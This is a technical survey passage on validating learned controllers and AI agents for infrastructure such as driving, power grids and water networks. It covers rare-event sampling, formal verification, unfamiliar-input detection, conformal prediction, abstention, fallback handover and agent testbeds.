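In traffic simulation, a disturbance is what all the other drivers do, second by second. The weight for a whole run is the product of the weights at every step, and this product can vary wildly. If engineers shift a standard normal disturbance by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps, the average squared weight rises from 1, its value without shifting, to e²⁵, or about 70 billion. If they shift it at only two steps, the average rises to 1.6. Liu and Feng say this growth is why most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars covered only short stretches of driving with a few other vehicles.

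In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated drivers around the tested car to behave dangerously at selected moments. They removed uneventful moments from the training data, so the networks that choose the manoeuvres learned from safety-critical data alone (Michigan Engineering, 2023). The simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time, but occasionally one cuts in or brakes at the worst moment. Feng and colleagues reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic.

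Later work has kept the same structure. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses it in a "driving intelligence test", which estimates a car's crash rate. At each critical moment, the simulator modifies the behaviour of one nearby vehicle and leaves the rest alone. It draws that vehicle's manoeuvre from a mixture, which can be written as

g = ε · f + (1 − ε) · c.

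Here f is normal driving behaviour, and c favours manoeuvres that a surrogate model rates as dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains that ε limits the effect of the surrogate's errors. With ε = 0.1, the weight f/g can't exceed 10 at a modified step, so one unexpected crash can't dominate the estimate. But if the surrogate wrongly rates a dangerous manoeuvre as harmless, that manoeuvre will occur only a tenth as often at those steps as in ordinary simulation.

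### Failures that the sampling misses

If the system in the earlier example fails when the disturbance is below −3.5 as well as when it is above 4, the true failure probability is about 0.00026, eight times higher than before. Engineers who don't know about the failures below −3.5 and draw from a normal distribution centred on 4 have about one chance in 31 trillion per run of drawing a value that low. Their 450 runs will still give an estimate of about 0.000032 with an apparent error of 10%, and they will see nothing wrong in the results.

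The formula is still correct on average, because if one of those one-in-31-trillion draws came up, its weight of several billion would make up for all the runs without one. In practice, it never comes up. Arief, Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, a 2021 conference paper first circulated in 2020. When the sampling leaves out one of two failure regions, the true error can grow exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the samples stays modest.

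They also measured the effect on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and a known answer. A common method, which fits a single normal distribution to the failures, found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though it reported a relative error below 5% in most settings. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

If engineers know both regions, they can draw half the runs from a distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −3.5, which gives a 10% error with about 680 runs. In general, they need one centre for each separate way to fail, usually at its most likely point. Arief and colleagues call these centres by their established name, "dominating points". If all of them are included, the number of runs needed grows with a power of log(1/p) instead of in proportion to 1/p.

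A neural network's dominating points aren't known in advance, so Arief and colleagues settle for an upper limit on the failure probability. They assume that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a success. If the pump controller copes with a burst of 50 litres a second when demand is 20% above normal, it must also cope with every smaller burst at lower demand. Each successful run therefore rules out failure in a box of milder conditions, and the method treats everything outside these boxes as a possible failure. A neural network simplifies the boundary of that region while keeping every possible failure inside it, and importance sampling then estimates the region's probability. This estimate can be higher than the true failure probability but, apart from sampling error, not lower.

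In one test, a simulated car followed a human-driven car for 60 seconds, and the human driver changed acceleration at random every four seconds. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. They estimate that plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that harder conditions are always worse, which can be false for driving software. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that passing a critical test generally does not imply passing less critical ones. The assumption could also be false for a pump controller. A large burst might trigger its alarm and start the spare pump, while a smaller one stays below the alarm threshold and slowly drains the tower. The method would then count the small burst as safe because the controller had handled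 the large one. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold in such cases and suggest describing the disturbances differently so that the assumption is true.

### When the disturbance model is wrong

All these estimates depend on f being correct. In the worked example, f is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 1.25, the probability of exceeding 4 is about 0.00069, 22 times higher. The 450 runs still give 0.000032 with an error of 10%, and more runs would reduce that error without bringing the estimate closer to 0.00069.

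Engineers can easily measure a standard deviation to within 25% on ordinary days, but demand forecasts may have larger errors in a heatwave, when there are few days to measure. Counting extremes wouldn't show which model is right either. In 1,000 days, engineers would expect 0.03 days above 4 under one model and 0.7 under the other, so they would probably see none under either model.

Testers can at least find out how much the answer depends on the disturbance model f. Importance sampling lets them do this without new simulations, because f affects only the weights and not the simulated outcomes. Reweighting the same 450 runs for a standard deviation of 1.25 would give the new probability with an error of about 8%. An operator should ask for results across a range of standard deviations. If a controller meets its target only when the standard deviation is below 1.1, better data on disturbances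 would be more useful than further simulation.

The assumption that disturbances are independent from one step to the next can matter even more. If sensor errors are independent, the probability that ten readings in a row are each at least two standard deviations too far to the left is about 4 in 100 million billion. If one badly mounted sensor causes all ten errors, the probability could be 2%. Warner and colleagues found that the truck collided only when the errors were biased to one side. The random errors they used had no lasting bias, so plain sampling was unlikely to produce that pattern, but a miscalibrated sensor could produce it all day. They set the size of the errors from a safety specification and argue that any sensor meeting it should be at least as safe. That holds only if the specification also limits lasting bias and if smaller errors never cause a new failure.

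Developers can check a model of other drivers' behaviour against accident statistics. *TeraSim* (2025) adjusts how often simulated drivers do dangerous things until the overall accident rate matches the real one. This rules out a model that makes driving far too safe or too dangerous. But a model with too many rear-end collisions and too few collisions caused by running red lights could still match the total, and a self-driving car may handle one of these much better than the other.

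### Testing whether a grid is still stable after conditions shift

Sometimes f itself changes. A grid's operators may have thousands of simulated faults from last year's conditions, each labelled stable or unstable, and want to know whether the system is still safe with this year's demand. Rerunning all the simulations could take too long. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that needs only the new conditions. A system counts as stable if the probability of leaving its safe range during a run is at most α, for example 5%.

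The method trains a neural network to turn each set of conditions into a few numbers that help predict how the system will respond. These numbers are distributed differently for stable and unstable cases. A new batch can contain both, so the method infers the unstable share from the batch's distribution. For example, if one of the numbers averages 0.3 for stable cases, 0.8 for unstable ones and 0.4 for this year's batch, the unstable share λ satisfies 0.3 + 0.5λ = 0.4, so λ is 20%, well above the limit. The actual test compares whole distributions instead of averages and sets its alarm threshold so that a safe system triggers it at most 10% of the time.

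Zheng and colleagues tried their test on 12,852 simulated cases from a standard 39-bus grid. When every case was stable, it raised a false alarm in 10% of trials, the rate it was designed to have. When 20% of cases were unstable, it missed the problem in 1% of trials. An alternative that compared the average predictions of a classifier, which predicted stability directly from the conditions, raised a false alarm every time. A simpler version of their test did about as well as the full one on this grid but failed on two mechanical systems.

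The test assumes that stable and unstable cases each look as they did last year, and that only their proportions have changed. If new solar farms raise the average score of stable cases to 0.4, the same batch could contain no unstable cases. Zheng and colleagues show that without some such assumption, two systems can produce identical past data and fall on opposite sides of the limit. The assumption held automatically in the grid experiment because they created the shift by changing the share of unstable cases. The result doesn't show how the test would perform after new equipment changed the grid's behaviour. Whenever there is time, they recommend simulating the new cases and counting the failures.

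### Proof over a bounded set of inputs

Formal verification does not require engineers to know how likely each disturbance is. They state a set of inputs and a property, such as "no line carries more than its rating", and try to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. Lee and colleagues explain that a proof can establish that there are no violations, which sampling can't, but that large systems quickly become too complex, so engineers often have to prove something about a simplified model. If the attempt fails without finding a counterexample, engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

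Many neural networks suit this approach because they consist of simple pieces. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and its largest value is easy to find.

Take the city from the earlier example, which buys cheap power over a line rated at 200 MW and the rest from a local plant. Suppose a tiny trained network sets the distant plant's output for a demand of D megawatts to

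D − 0.95 · max(0, D − 202).

The correct rule would have 1 in place of 0.95 and 200 in place of 202. Engineers find the worst overload for demands between 150 and 260 MW by checking both states of the unit. When it is off, the output equals the demand and reaches at most 202 MW. When it is on, the output rises slowly to 204.9 MW at a demand of 260 MW. No demand in the range can overload the line by more than 4.9 MW, or about 2.5%. If the operator always moves 5 MW from the distant plant to the local one, the line will never be overloaded within that range.

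A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check in turn. Engineers instead give the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program that handles linear formulas and yes-or-no choices together. If z must lie between L (negative) and U (positive), these conditions describe a unit with output *y* exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·s, y ≤ z − L·(1 − s), with s = 0 or 1.

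The solver searches for the demand that causes the largest overload, discarding groups of combinations that can't produce a larger overload than the worst found so far. If it runs out of time, it returns a valid upper limit on the overload, which may be much larger than the true worst case. Arief and colleagues use the same kind of solver to find the dominating points of their learned failure region.

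Since about 2020, power-system researchers have used such solvers on neural networks for DC optimal power flow. They calculate the largest limit violation and the largest extra cost that a given network can cause anywhere in a stated range of demand. Operators can't get these worst-case guarantees from test averages. If 3,000 random cases show no overload above 5%, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.1% of cases could still exceed that, by any amount, whereas a worst-case guarantee limits the overload in every case within the stated range.

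The guarantee applies to one trained network, one set of equations and one range of inputs. In the city example, a demand of 300 MW is outside the range, and the overload would be 6.9 MW. If hot weather cut the line's rating to 180 MW, the overload at a demand of 260 MW would be 24.9 MW. Retraining the network would require a new proof. A proof based on the DC equations also doesn't cover low voltages. Proofs with the full AC equations are harder because they are nonlinear, and solvers usually have to replace them with approximations that give looser limits.

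The range can also be too wide. If it allows demand at each of 99 loads to vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, it includes combinations that will never occur, such as offices at full demand while the homes beside them use as little as possible. The worst case may be one of these, and the resulting limit could lead engineers to reject a network that would work well in practice. Engineers can exclude such combinations by requiring neighbouring loads to rise and fall together, but the proof then no longer covers a storm that blacks out a third of the homes at peak demand and leaves the offices running.

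## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and falling back safely

A proof that covers demand up to 260 MW helps an operator only if there is a way to detect when demand goes higher, for example to 300 MW. Software can check whether a single quantity is within a fixed range. Most models have too many inputs for that, so developers add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input looks. When the score passes a threshold, the system abstains and a fallback takes over, such as the old pump rules, a slower calculation or a person. Developers have to test the detector and the fallback as well as the model.

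### Scores and thresholds

The simplest scores measure how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance suits data that form one oval cloud, and the distance to the nearest few training records works for other shapes. Neither can detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal, such as the suburb's new electric cars.

Another score measures how much several models disagree. Suppose five forecasters, trained on different samples of the same records, predict 812, 815, 809, 814 and 811 MW for an ordinary evening. The standard deviation is about 2 MW. For a freezing evening they predict 790, 905, 840, 1,010 and 870 MW, and the standard deviation rises to 74 MW. The models agree on ordinary evenings because the records contain many of them, but they extrapolate differently to severe cold.

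Zhang uses disagreement to separate unfamiliar conditions from ordinary randomness in a learned controller for a local grid. Several networks, called critics, each predict a distribution of future rewards for a proposed action. The average variance within these distributions measures ordinary risk. The unfamiliarity score is

U = (1/B) Σ W(P_b, P*)²,

where P_b is one of B predicted distributions, P* is their average, and W is the optimal-transport distance between two distributions.

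Physical consistency checks compare readings that have to agree. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of them on a water network. One checks whether the flow through a pump matches the pump's reported on or off status, and another checks whether a tank's level changes as its inflow meter implies. These checks don't need a similar event in the training data, but two wrong readings that agree can pass them.

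Developers often set the threshold at the value that 95% of scores on familiar, held-out data fall below. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but it doesn't determine what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

### Testing the detector

Developers can measure how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs by withholding a condition from the training data of both the model and the detector, then presenting it among ordinary cases. A common summary is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

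Zhang compared several scores on simulated days with sensor noise, manipulated readings, demand surges, solar failures and demand patterns from other places. The table also shows how well each score tracked harm, measured by how much worse the controller did than a reference. The detection figures for disagreement come from an ensemble of 11 critics.

| Score | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra limit breaches |
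|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among critics | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Distance to nearest records | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

All three scores detected unfamiliar days well, but only disagreement usefully predicted how badly the controller would do. A mild day with unusual demand may be far from the training data and still easy to manage, so a detector with a high AUROC can hand control to the fallback on many harmless days. Developers should report both how well a score detects unfamiliar days and how well it predicts the controller's performance.

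The choice of test cases can also flatter a detector. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *MGSB*, look for leaks in a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying water and air. Their network relies less on the pressure readings when these look corrupted, and more on a stored description of the flow pattern. They report an out-of-distribution F1 score of 0.783, where

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision (P) is the share of leak alarms that are right, and recall (R) is the share of leaks found. The test inputs had 30% of their values randomly deleted and noise added to the rest, so the score mostly measures tolerance of bad sensor data.

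Suleiman and colleagues had also left out 16 cases on the boundary between two flow patterns, which their experts often classified differently. Including them lowered the score by 3.5 points to 0.748, although the paper reports a fall of 4.6. Ambiguous cases are among the most useful for testing a detector, so 0.748 is the better guide. The paper also reports a separate score, weighted towards inputs far from the training data, as 0.672 in one place and 0.933 in another, so neither value is reliable.

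### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar hours and raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones, and one hour in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The share of its alarms that are right is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019,

or about 0.2%. In 10,000 hours, which is almost 14 months, the control room would get about 500 false alarms and probably one real one.

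Catching every unfamiliar hour would barely change this. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would take 3.6 years of familiar hours without a false alarm.

Adding more checks can increase false alarms. *HydroJEV* sets each threshold so that about 2.5% of event-free runs exceed it. If the ten checks were independent, at least one would raise an alarm in 22% of event-free runs (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Requiring alarms in three consecutive hours would reduce this. If each hour had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only one three-hour period in 8,000 would trigger a warning, but warnings of real events would arrive two hours later. A drifting sensor could still trigger false warnings, because it can cause many false alarms in a row.

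The catch rate of real detectors also varies. In *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) gave each pressure sensor its own neural network, trained to reconstruct normal readings. The neural network raises an alarm when its recent errors exceed the largest error in training. The researchers tested ten sensors on a simulated 32-node water network over 5,000 half-hourly readings, with a pipe blocked for 1,000 of them. One sensor flagged all 1,000 readings when pipe 7 was blocked but only 173 when pipe 23 was blocked. Another raised 349 false alarms in 104 days, more than three a day. Three sensors raised no false alarms, but two of them missed the pipe 7 blockage completely.

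Li and colleagues treat slow background leaks as a lasting change, and their system retrains when it detects one. The system can then keep looking for blockages, but if nobody investigates the leak, it will treat the leak as normal.

How much false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. If each one returns the pumps to their old rules for an hour, a 5% rate may waste only a little electricity. The same rate would be unacceptable if each one sent a crew to dig up a road.

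### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a forecast a margin of error with a guarantee attached. Developers take *n* held-out records, calculate the size of the forecaster's error on each and sort the errors. For a 90% target, they use the error at position

k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up,

as the margin on each side of every new forecast. With 99 records, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 30 MW, a forecast of 800 MW becomes an interval from 770 to 830 MW, which contains the actual demand with a probability of at least 90%.

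The guarantee requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any forecaster and any pattern of errors, although a poor forecaster produces wide intervals. Many versions widen the margin for inputs that look difficult, and the system can abstain when the interval is too wide to be useful.

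Infrastructure data usually violate the assumption of exchangeability. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) lists seasons, trends and the correlation between successive readings as reasons why weather records do so. If a cold snap makes normally distributed forecast errors three times as large, the 90% interval covers only about 42% of outcomes. The coverage guarantee is also an average, so a forecaster could miss on every one of the coldest 5% of days and still reach 90% over the year by covering about 95% of the others.

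There are two common ways to repair prediction intervals when conditions change. The first, which *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes for covariate shift, is to weight old records by how much more often such inputs now occur. Weighting can't help at −15 °C if the records contain no hour that cold. The second is to use an adaptive method, which widens the intervals after misses and narrows them after successes. *EnergyMamba* (2026) uses one to predict energy consumption because fixed intervals can miss during extreme events. But an adaptive method widens its intervals only after a miss, so it gives the least protection in the first hours of a cold snap. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) notes that researchers have almost always tested such methods in a single climate or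 operating regime.

Detecting a shift doesn't show how much it will harm a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain classification tasks through the first months of COVID-19. Coverage, here the share of outcomes inside the predicted set, fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard shift detectors flagged all eight, but signal strength was almost unrelated to the drop in coverage, with a correlation of at most 0.19.

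### Leak diagnosis that can decline to answer

Abstention suits leak repair because digging in the wrong place is expensive, while a small leak can usually wait. In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that either recommends where to dig or abstains.

The system divides a network into zones. For each alarm, it simulates the possible explanations in EPANET: a leak in each zone, a surge in demand, a faulty sensor, a wrongly set valve, or nothing at all. It then measures how badly each one fits the pressure readings:

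ρ = √(average squared difference) / σ,

where σ is the sensor noise. A value near 1 means that noise alone could explain the difference. The system turns these fits into probabilities, with a penalty for explanations that have more adjustable values. Without the penalty, a leak of adjustable size and position could fit a demand surge too easily.

It recommends digging only if the evidence passes six checks. In the main test these were:

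- a leak is the best explanation, and leaks have a combined probability of at least 50%
- the suspected area contains no more than 60 junctions
- the best explanation leads the next by at least 12 percentage points
- no rival explanation has a probability above 20%
- ρ is at most 3
- the recommended action breaks no safety limit.

If a check fails, the system can request more measurements or pass the case to a person, along with the reason for each failure. A language model also reviews the numbers, but it can only add a rejection, not overturn one.

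| Test | Junctions / zones / pressure sensors | Events | Declined to recommend digging | Correct when it recommended digging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXA7, simulated | 381 / 15 / 30 | 550 | 59.5% | 96.0% |
| KY4, simulated | 959 / 25 / 40 | 550 | 65.6% | 96.3% |
| City H, simulated | 920 / 25 / 38 | 550 | 74.4% | 91.5% |
| City D, simulated | 541 / 15 / 23 | 550 | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| L-Town benchmark | 782 / 25 / 33 | 33 | 88% | 4 of 4 |
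| City D repair records | 541 / 15 / 23 | 194 | 97.4% | 3 of 5 |

The refusal rate on EXA7 overstates the system's failures, because only 300 of the 550 events were leaks and declining to dig was the correct response to the other 250. The system recommended digging 223 times and named the right zone in 214 of them, so it missed or misplaced 86 leaks. When the same simulation method had to name a zone for every leak, it was right 82% of the time. Abstention therefore made the recommendations more reliable but left more leaks unlocated. Mu and colleagues also cite a weaker baseline, a retrieval method that located only 95 of the 300 leaks.

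A simpler rule, using one confidence threshold calibrated on labelled examples, did slightly better on EXA7. On the same test events, 99.4% of its recommendations were correct, compared with 97.9% for the six checks. The checks' main advantages are that they give reasons and don't need labels, which utilities rarely have. A conformal version, set to allow at most 5% errors among its recommendations, made 0.6% and acted on 36.6% of events. However, the calibration and test events came from the same simulator, so exchangeability held by design.

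L-Town is a harder test because the organisers of a public competition generated its readings with a modified copy of the network model, whose parameters differed by up to 10%. When forced to answer for every leak, the system located only five of the 33 correctly. When allowed to decline, it acted on four leaks, all strong and sudden, and located all four correctly. It declined the other 29, including one it had located correctly. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 40%. A threshold on leak probability alone would have got three out of four right, so the measured advantage of the extra checks on L-Town is one leak.

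A Chinese utility supplied the City D records, which consist of its network model and 256 repair orders from 2025. Mu and colleagues could reliably locate 194 of the repairs. These locations are real, but the leaks had no pressure readings, so the team simulated the readings. The median leak lost 0.106 litres a second and changed the pressure at the sensors by about 2 millimetres of water, while the noise was 150 millimetres.

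With so little signal, the system recommended excavating for only five of the 194 leaks and was right about three. It also recommended one excavation across the 50 simulated cases without a leak. With stricter thresholds, it declined to recommend any excavation in either group. If it had been forced to answer for every leak, it would have been right about 23. A better algorithm couldn't have done much more, because only 17 leaks would stand out clearly even with a gauge at every junction and the readings combined in the best possible way over several nights.

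The team therefore added a second option, sending a crew with listening equipment to search a whole district. It relies on flow meters, since a leak raises its district's inflow by the amount it loses. For readings averaged over five nights, the rise had to exceed

3.4 × 0.10 / √5 ≈ 0.15 litres a second,

where 0.10 is the assumed error of one night's measurement. The system named a district for 85 of the 194 leaks, all correctly, and declined the other 109. It raised no false alarms in 50 controls. These flows were also simulated. With other assumed meter errors, the system covered between 29% and 56% of the leaks and was right at least 98% of the time. Night-time use in a real district may vary by more than the assumed error, so the perfect score needs confirmation with real meters.

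### Telling faults from attacks

Operators also need to know what caused an alarm, because a burst main needs a repair crew and falsified readings need a security team. *HydroJEV*, which shares its lead author with the leak study, tests how well the cause can be identified from simulated six-hour records from C-Town, a network with 388 junctions. The possible causes are an attack, a physical fault, unusual but legitimate operation, and a faulty sensor. The score is the F1 averaged over the four causes.

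A conventional classifier trained on 200 labelled records scored between 0.89 and 0.93 on familiar types of event. When the team removed each type from the training data before testing on it, the score fell to between 0.23 and 0.26, close to guessing. Part of this fall was unavoidable because bursts were the only physical faults in the training data, so removing them left the classifier with no examples of physical faults.

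Jev, a general model that chooses a cause from written definitions, scored about 0.63 on the same events without any labelled examples. It had no such advantage on entirely new families of events, where it averaged 0.51 and the classifier with all its training data averaged 0.69.

The full system accepts Jev's answer only if Jev identifies a harmless cause (normal operation or a faulty sensor) and a set of hand-written rules agrees. It sends everything else to a slower language model. On familiar types of event, it accepted 69 of 200 records and was right about 84% of them. On new events designed to resemble other causes, it accepted 76 of 200 and was right about only 58%. Those 76 included 21 attacks and ten pump trips that it wrongly accepted as harmless.

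The system therefore deferred slightly less often on unfamiliar events, although it should have deferred more often. Overall accuracy didn't fall, mainly because the slower model missed many of the same attacks.

### Testing the handover

A leak detection system can abstain when a leak is small, but a grid needs a setting for every battery and generator at all times. Zhang's controller therefore hands over to an optimal power flow calculation when a state's score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Zhang collects simulated critical states, in which the controller does much worse than a reference, and picks the score that 90% of them exceed. In tests on separate days, the fallback took over on 75.8% of days and removed 94.0% of the excess limit breaches in critical states. With a looser threshold, it took over on 61.5% of days and removed 88.0% of those breaches.

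That is a good safety result, but it means the conventional optimiser ran on most days. Zhang gives no separate figure for ordinary days, and an operator would need one to judge whether the learned controller is worth having. The leak system also declined most cases in its hardest tests, but no other automatic method took over, so those leaks went unrepaired.

A handover works only if

detection delay + decision time + time for the fallback to take effect < time until damage.

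In the burst-main example, the water level in the tower fell 0.9 metres an hour. If the level starts 1.8 metres above its minimum, there are two hours to act. Suppose the detector needs 45 minutes of readings, the operator takes 20 minutes to respond and a crew takes 70 minutes to reach and close a valve. That adds up to 135 minutes, so the crew finishes 15 minutes too late. To test whether the alarm comes early enough, developers start each event at a known time and record whether and when the alarm arrives.

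A system can score well on accuracy even if it takes hours or days to detect a problem. On L-Town, the leak system compares the 24 hours after a leak starts with the 24 hours before, and the district search typically uses five nights of data. *HydroJEV*'s records end two to six hours after the event begins. Those delays may be acceptable for a slow leak but are far too long for a burst that empties a tower.

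Developers should also force handovers at bad moments, such as when the tower is nearly empty or a pump is starting. Zhang's fallback optimises one time step at a time, so in the afternoon it might drain a battery that the grid needs in the evening. If the score hovers around the threshold, control could switch back and forth between the AI and the fallback, repeatedly restarting pumps. A lower threshold for returning control to the AI prevents most of this switching.

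An event that causes the AI to abstain, such as a citywide power cut, can also disable the fallback it hands over to. Developers need to measure the fallback's success rate during these events, because its success rate on ordinary days is of little use.

If the fallback is a person, the test has to include many requests at once, as the backlog of confirmation requests in San Francisco showed. *HydroJEV* sent 62% to 66% of its records for review, and its main reviewer, a language model, typically took about 31 seconds for each. If a person needed five minutes for each alarm and a storm caused 40 in an hour, a screen that settled a third of them would still leave about 27, or more than two hours' work. Drills should take place during normal shifts and include a realistic number of false alarms, because an operator who has dismissed 500 of them may respond slowly to a real one.

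### Can abstention make up for incomplete testing?

If a system always hands over control in unfamiliar conditions, its developers don't have to test it in all of them. In the earlier example, 2% of days were severely cold, and the tests included none of them. A detector that missed 5% of those days would leave the AI in control on 0.1% of all days. Even if the AI failed on every one of them, the risk would be 20 times lower than before, provided the fallback worked.

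The problem with the 5% figure is that developers measure it on unfamiliar conditions that they thought of, and the detector often has the same training data, sensors and blind spots as the model. A disagreement score stays low if all the forecasters make the same mistake. In the COVID-19 study, the classifiers that failed worst became more confident as they failed. *HydroJEV*'s results on look-alike events also support the objection, since Jev and the hand-written rules agreed on the wrong answer in 32 of the 76 records they accepted.

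The objection is strongest against detectors that learn from the same data as the model. It is weaker against physical checks, because power must balance at every bus whether or not the training data contained a similar day. Abstention also worked in the City D results, because the system could compare the expected signal with the sensor noise and didn't need to have seen such small leaks before.

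Letting the AI abstain can reduce the testing needed where an independent detector exists and the fallback has time to act. To assess how independent the detector is, developers can count how many of the AI's errors in testing it caught. They can also withhold one type of event at a time from training and report the lowest catch rate as well as the average. The catch rate for an unforeseen event could still be lower than any of these.

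## Testing language models and AI agents for control rooms

The detectors in the previous section compare new inputs with the developers' records. An operator who buys a general language model usually has no such records, because vendors rarely disclose the training text. The model also accepts any text, from a structured fault report to a dispatcher's hurried question.

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads the situation, calls a tool such as a power-flow program, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it gives an answer or operates equipment. This adds further unknowns, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools, the equipment or data it works with, and the harness, which is the software that runs the loop. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested four models on the same 41 power-engineering problems in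 two harnesses. One model, GLM-4.6, averaged 0.78 out of 1 in the OpenCode harness and 0.44 in Aider, which is designed for editing code. These scores come from single runs, but the other three models also scored lower in Aider.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean for a language model

The earlier definition depends on p_train(x), the probability of an input in the training data, which an operator can't estimate for a language model. Even a vendor would find the definition hard to use, because almost every page-long outage report is a sequence of words that has never occurred before, and the model handles most of them well.

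A test can still be called out-of-distribution relative to the training data that developers add themselves. *OracleTSC* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, an older model, to run the traffic lights at one simulated junction, then used it at another without retraining. The second junction was out-of-distribution for the added training, whatever the original model's training data included about traffic lights. Average travel time there was 517.5 seconds, compared with 594.9 for the baseline.

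Some benchmarks define unfamiliar conditions more loosely, as conditions that differ from the main set of test cases. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five language models on restoring power to customers after a fault. It then tested them on altered cases, which changed which switches normally stand open, raised local generation relative to demand by 50%, or pushed equipment towards 95% of its rating. None of the 15 comparisons showed a clear change in performance. But nobody had trained the models on the main cases either, so there is no reason to think the original grids were more familiar to them than the altered ones. The result suggests that the altered cases were about as hard as the main ones, but it is little evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar cases.

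Operators can write cases that the training data can't contain, for example by inventing substation names or using a switching rule they adopted last week. But the new part may not matter. A model could handle an invented name easily and still misread kilowatts as megawatts in an ordinary report. It is more practical to find out which changes to the setting make the system fail, and how large those changes have to be.

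### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Two testbeds from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and CESER, the cybersecurity office of the US Department of Energy, show the same change of approach. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users of the first, Mjölnir, upload a model that supports grid operation or planning and run simulated attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or been compromised. Most of this concerns deliberate attacks, but a model that can't handle the loss of a data feed will fail whether an intruder or a storm caused the loss.

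Stormbreaker followed in July 2026 and extends the platform to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that conventional benchmarks compare models fairly by running them through a fixed set of problems, but can miss how the whole system will perform in a changing control room because they change only the model. Stormbreaker offers two alternatives, configuration transfer and limit discovery. The announcement includes no test results, so the examples below are invented.

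In configuration transfer, testers change one or more components, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. Suppose a Californian grid operator uses an assistant to list the lines that are out of service before staff approve another outage. The testers have 200 past requests with known answers. They shorten the assistant's instructions, removing a reminder to check time zones, and switch the outage database from local time to UTC.

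| Correct lists out of 200 (invented) | Database in local time | Database in UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 194 | 193 |
| Shortened instructions | 194 | 158 |

Either change alone adds almost no errors, so testers who changed only one component at a time would have approved both. Together the changes add 36 errors, because a line that went out at 2 p.m. in summer now has an outage time of 21:00, and the assistant treats the outage as still to come and leaves the line off the list.

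As with driving scenarios, testers can save work by covering pairs of changes instead of every combination. With five components in three versions each, there are 243 possible configurations, but only 51 are needed to cover a starting configuration and every change to one or two of its components.

In limit discovery, testers make one scenario harder in steps until the model fails. Suppose a water company has an agent that recommends which valves to close after a main bursts. The testers simulate the same burst with more and more pressure sensors offline, running the simulation 20 times at each step.

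| Sensors silent (invented) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right valves, out of 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 2 |

The agent's limit seems to lie between 30% and 40% of the sensors being silent. But 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The limit also applies only to this burst. The agent might fail with 10% of the sensors silent if there were a second burst or if firefighters were drawing water.

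The testers also need to know whether the task is still possible. If a conventional search program fails on the same readings at 40%, there may be too little information to locate the burst, and the right response would be to ask for a crew. From that level on, testers should mark a confident guess as a failure even if it happens to be correct.

### How agents perform on grid problems

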